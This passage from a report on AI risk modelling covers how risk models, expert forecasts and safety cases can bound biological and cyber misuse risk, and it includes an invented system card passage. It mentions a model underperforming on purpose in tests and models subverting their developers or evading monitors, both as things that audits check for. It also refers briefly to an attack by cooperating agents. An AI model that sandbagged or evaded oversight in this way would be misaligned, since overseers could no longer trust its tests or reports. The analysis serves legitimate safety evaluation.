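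or one success every 40 years. At best, an AI model can make a step certain. If the chance of getting through a step is p, help with that step alone can multiply the number of successes by at most 1/p.

| Step | Chance without the model | Largest possible multiplier | Successes a year if the step becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Obtaining materials | 0.2 | 5 | 0.125 |
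| Laboratory work | 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Release | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 |

A company that tests only planning can find at most a doubling of the risk, even if its model scores perfectly. A model that raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 0.1 to only 0.2 also doubles the risk. A company with limited time should therefore test the hardest steps first, even though easy steps such as planning are usually cheaper to test.

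The example also shows a weakness in the bottleneck argument, which holds that beginners will still fail at the hardest step. Suppose a company has proved that its model doesn't help with laboratory work, but the model makes success at the other three steps certain. The number of successful attacks rises twentyfold, to 0.5 a year. Nine in ten attackers who reach the laboratory step still fail there, but many more reach it, and those who succeed no longer fail at the last step. The bottleneck argument works only if the company also limits the model's help with the other steps, or if the hardest step is nearly impossible.

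Tests of the four steps can't measure how many people try. If encouragement from a helpful chatbot raised the share of the group who make an attempt each year from 5 percent to 20 percent, successes would quadruple even if nobody became more skilled.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose that one attacker in ten is a trained biologist who always obtains the materials and completes the laboratory work. The others never complete the laboratory work, and obtain the materials one time in nine. The average chances of completing the two steps are still 0.2 for the materials and 0.1 for the laboratory work, but a tenth of attempts now get through both, compared with a fiftieth before. The group has 0.125 successes a year without any help, five times the earlier figure. Making the laboratory work certain for everyone only doubles this, to 0.25.

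The 1/p rule still works if p is the chance that people who already have the materials get through the laboratory step, which is 0.5 in this version. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates tend to leave out such dependencies. In this example, leaving them out would make the model's help look five times as important as it is and the existing danger look one-fifth of its actual size.

### Asking experts for the numbers

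No one has records from which to calculate how often people attempt biological attacks with AI, so risk modellers ask experts to estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to its memo on the study, it asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Models have since outscored individual virologists on troubleshooting questions, so the higher figure may be nearer to what those experts would say now. But troubleshooting is only one of the abilities the experts were asked to assume.

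*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates risk from hypothetical study results. If AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and a study of attack planning also found a significant effect, the paper estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. It bases this estimate on historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events.

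That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, according to the full report, or about $100 billion in damage. The figures imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 divided by 0.0085), so the result depends heavily on an assumption about severity that no one can check by testing a model. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates. All the forecasts were highly uncertain. If the reviewers had seen the report's figure before giving their own, their agreement supports it less than independent estimates would.

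The laboratory trial with 153 beginners is relevant to the 10 percent condition. Although it found no clear benefit from language models, its data were consistent with an increase of just over 10 percentage points in the success rate. The trial didn't measure exactly what the report describes, but someone who accepts the report's reasoning can't treat the trial as proof that the danger is absent.

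Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the result of a repeat of the trial would change the chance of a large human-caused outbreak. The forecasters expected that chance to double if the repeat found that models made beginners five times as likely to succeed. In the four-step example, a fivefold improvement at one step would multiply successes by five. The forecasters expected a smaller increase, evidently because they thought that beginners account for only part of the danger, or that success in the trial would only partly carry over to a real attack. If beginners accounted for a quarter of the risk and nothing else changed, making them five times as successful would double the total (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

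A company could use an estimate like this to say what a trial result means for the public. Its claim would still rest on opinion, but readers could compare that opinion with other people's.

### Expert estimates for cyberattacks

Researchers have tried a similar approach with hacking. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts used results on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, to estimate the chance that an attacker would succeed in creating malware. Their estimates ranged from 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and from 40 to 65 percent with models that could solve every Cybench challenge. Strong models can now solve nearly all of them, so companies now face a situation close to the one the experts disagreed about most.

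*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger attempt, led by the research group SaferAI. The team built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The four-step example contains the first three, and multiplying its result by the average harm from an outbreak would add the fourth.

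The team first estimated each risk with little or no use of AI, drawing on past attacks, intelligence about current attackers and expert review. It then asked how the four quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, another set of security tasks. For one of the nine attacks, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts. Finally, the team drew values at random from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same procedure for AI risks in general.

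AI available at the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine risk models. The estimates rose significantly further for AI that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across all the attacks, so a company that measured only the chance of success would miss other ways AI adds to the danger.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. Still, the least certain numbers were the ones that capability tests provide the least evidence about. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see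 exactly where they disagree.

### The structure of a safety case

A risk model produces an estimate, and a safety case is an argument that uses that estimate and other evidence to support a decision. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The people responsible for a system start its safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. A system card, by contrast, usually describes one model at the time of its release.

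Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what a safety case might look like for a company that says its model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. They call this an argument from inability, and thought it was the argument companies were already making, openly or not. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
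2. This is true because the model doesn't enable known kinds of attack, and the company will notice and respond to new kinds after release.
3. The model doesn't enable known attacks because it fails to enable the easiest ones that could do serious harm. For example, it can't make a person without technical training as good as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
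4. The evidence for this is that the model scores below a threshold on chosen test tasks. The threshold comes from measuring how well novices and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search.
5. The low score reflects low ability, because the testers elicited the model's abilities properly and the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

Each move from a general claim to more specific ones depends on the claim that nothing important has been left out. A company that says three kinds of attack cover the danger has to give reasons for thinking there isn't a fourth. Goemans and colleagues support some of these claims with evidence, such as outside review, and acknowledge that others are assumptions.

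They also attach "defeaters" to the argument, specific reasons why a step might fail. Commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly on, so an outsider should check the choice. A government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws, so the company should set its threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. Even a good plan to withdraw the model in an emergency might fail because withdrawal would be so expensive.

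The template's third step is open to question. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't enable the easiest harmful attacks is unlikely to be a concern for other attacks. This is plausible if skills build on one another. But AI systems' abilities are often uneven, and the easiest attack for a person may not be the easiest for a model, so the company would need to test some harder attacks too.

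Parts of the template are out of date. It uses capture-the-flag challenges as the test tasks, so a company couldn't complete the fourth step for a model that has saturated them. The company would have to argue instead that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to. Goemans and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that no language model's release had led to a new kind of cyberattack, but since then hundreds of cooperating agents have attacked Hugging Face, which was arguably a new kind of attack.

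A well-structured argument can still be unsound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents a similar sketch and warns that a case built from it might not be sufficient even for near-future models. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because a company can argue carefully about the scenarios it chose and never look for others.

Researchers also disagree about whether a safety case should state the risk as a number. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for its more capable future models and said that a case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues chose a standard stated in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. But they suggested that future cases attach a probability to each claim, because their own template treats every claim as either true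 or false. A company could do this without claiming to know the overall risk precisely, and readers would learn which claim it trusted least.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has proposed using safety cases before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

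A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The document has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it from outside systems and monitors what it does. Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all affected training at once if a problem such as a newly found security hole might invalidate the case.

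Requiring written dissent and a plan to pause would correct faults that reviewers have found in system cards. A company whose employees have to write down the best objections can't easily publish only the evidence in its favour. To plan a pause for when the argument fails, somebody has to decide in advance what would count as failure. The procedure would apply at the stage when the July attack took place, which a safety case for release would not have covered.

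But the proposal is mainly about models that misbehave, so it wouldn't by itself explain why a biology score is safe. The dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the argument. OpenAI says it will publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but the news report doesn't mention a promise to publish the safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put companies "miles ahead of where we are today".

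In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The agreements it signed that month give a better idea of what such a case might claim. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four are specific enough for an outsider to refute.

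### A passage from an invented system card

The invented company with the biology quiz could make a much better argument about its next model, Larch, without writing hundreds of pages. The following passage uses the four-step attack, and all its figures are invented.

> The threat is people with little training in biology who want to cause an outbreak. We estimate that there are 100 such people and that five of them try each year. They have to plan the work, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, and their chances of completing these steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. Without Larch, we expect 0.025 successes a year. We consider more than 0.1 a year unacceptable.

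The company says who the attackers are, so readers know its verdict doesn't cover trained biologists. It also admits the limit is its own choice. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which regulators would compare a developer's estimates with a limit set beforehand. Until such a limit exists, someone who thinks one successful attack every ten years is intolerable can reject the company's verdict at this step of the argument.

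> Test: We tested the laboratory step in a trial, because help with that step could increase the risk most. We randomly assigned 300 beginners to two equal groups, one with Larch and the internet and one with the internet alone. They had eight weeks to complete a harmless version of the work. We tested planning with written questions.

The company justifies the trial by the threat rather than by what was available. Readers can also see that the company tested only two of the four steps.

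> **Elicitation**
>
> Participants used a helpful-only version of Larch with search and biology software, after four hours of practice. This version refused 12 of about 40,000 requests. On the written test, Larch's score stopped rising after 40 attempts at each question.

The number of refusals shows that the helpful-only version really was helpful, and the last sentence shows that the testers didn't stop while the score was still climbing. The four hours of practice are easier to criticise, since an attacker might spend months learning to use the model.

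> In the laboratory, 18 of 150 people succeeded with Larch and 15 of 150 without it. Larch users were 1.2 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.3. Larch did so well on the written test that we assume its users always succeed at planning, which doubles the risk. Our central estimate is 0.06 successes a year, and our upper estimate is 0.115. We cannot rule out that Larch exceeds our limit, so we are releasing it with our stronger safeguards.

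The company found no statistically significant benefit in the laboratory, but it doesn't claim that there was none. It multiplies 0.025 by 2 for planning and by 1.2 for laboratory work to get its central estimate, and replaces the 1.2 with 2.3 to get its upper estimate. The interval covers only the effect of chance in the trial, not doubts about whether there are 100 people who want to cause an outbreak.

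> Before the trial, we decided to use ordinary safeguards if the upper estimate was below 0.1, and not to release Larch if the central estimate was above 0.1. The internet group had 15 successes, so our verdict would have changed to ordinary safeguards if there had been 15 or fewer successes with Larch, and to no release if there had been more than 30.

This is the falsification condition that STREAM asks for and that Reed and colleagues didn't find in any card. It shows that the test could have changed the company's decision in either direction. It also shows that the decision was close, because three fewer successes among Larch users would have led to weaker safeguards. A reader might reasonably want a larger trial before the company relaxes its safeguards based on such a small difference.

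> **Limitations.** Attackers may have more than eight weeks, so the trial may understate Larch's help. We therefore based our safeguards on the upper estimate. We did not test whether Larch helps people obtain materials, which could multiply the risk by up to five. Until we do, Larch will refuse detailed questions about this unless they come from a laboratory we have verified.

For each limitation, the company gives the direction or size of its effect and says what it did about it. The second limitation is serious because if Larch made it certain that attackers could obtain materials, the central estimate would rise to 0.3, well above the level at which the company said it wouldn't release the model. The company's release decision therefore depends on the refusals working, and the next page of the card would have to report how often testers got past them.

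### If the numbers are guesses

The most obvious objection to the Larch card is that the company made up its most important number, the number of people who want to cause an outbreak. The company assumed 100, but nobody can count such people to within a factor of two. If there were 200, the central estimate would be 0.12, and the company's own rule would have blocked the release.

This is a good reason not to let the final number decide the matter alone. Goemans and colleagues worry that attaching a numerical risk threshold to test results would suggest more rigour than anyone can achieve. For similar reasons, the paper that gives the cyber estimates warns decision-makers not to rely on its exact figures. A company can also get the answer it wants by adjusting several inputs slightly. If it lowers each of the four chances by a fifth, which hardly anyone could prove wrong, the final number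 falls by 59 percent. A written dissent like the one OpenAI proposes would help, because its writer could recalculate the final number with inputs less convenient for the company.

But a company that writes only "low risk" has made the same guesses without disclosing them. It must have assumed that few people would try, that most would fail, or that the harm would be limited. If the company publishes its estimate, critics can say which number is wrong and work out whether it matters. Some conclusions also hold even if the guesses are wrong. In the central estimate, Larch multiplies the number of successes by 2.4 whether 100 or 200 people want to attack, and the laboratory is still the most important step to test.

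Experts can also learn from results. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial more accurately than the experts in biosecurity and virology. After participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak were notably closer together, and most had lowered theirs slightly. These revisions show that an experiment can change the estimates, whereas we can't tell whether one would change a verdict given without reasons. The closer agreement doesn't prove that the participants are right, especially since they had all just seen the same trial.

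For now, a company could give broad bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, and show how the verdict changes when the most doubtful inputs change. Larch's estimates would fall on both sides of 0.1, so the company would have to say that it didn't know whether the model was above or below its limit, which is what it concluded anyway.

### If the details help attackers

An attacker could use a table of steps and chances to decide where to concentrate, so a company shouldn't publish one for a real pathogen. The invented passage avoids most of this danger because it names only the general stages of any such project and gives no method. A more cautious company could replace the names of the steps with letters and still publish the size of the trial, the interval and the rule for changing the verdict.

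Secrecy weakens the argument because readers who can't see the steps can't notice that one is missing. Goemans and colleagues note that even the developer may not know about some methods of attack, because governments keep them secret, and they suggest working with national security agencies. A government institute could also vouch for the full list, just as STREAM allows one to vouch for test details.

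Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how an outside body can be open about what it leaves out. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. One gap is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Companies could use similar rules for the safety arguments they write themselves.

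### If the work takes too long

Laboratory trials are slow, and Anthropic said in 2024 that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. A company that began both on the day it finished training a model would miss its release date.

Most of the work doesn't depend on the finished model, though. Months before the model is ready, the company can describe the attackers, estimate the steps, choose the tests and decide what result would change its mind. It can then use the same risk model for several releases and update only the parts that a new model affects, which is how other industries keep a safety case current. Trials are harder to schedule. If a company ran them regularly, as the METR post on the laboratory trial proposed, it could apply stronger safeguards to any model that differed much from the last one tested, until the next trial was finished.

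Using AI to produce the estimates would also save time, but Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often gave much lower estimates than human experts of how far AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The two groups agreed fairly well about chances of success. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable AI. A company that relied on them could get a reassuring answer and have too much confidence in it.

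Some delay is unavoidable. OpenAI says that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour "slow the pace of model releases", and it accepts this in exchange for greater confidence. A company that waits eight weeks for a trial could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. That risk is a reason to adopt common rules, or to release a model with stronger safeguards while the trial runs. It doesn't excuse a company from writing a passage like the one about Larch, which would add about a page to a system card.
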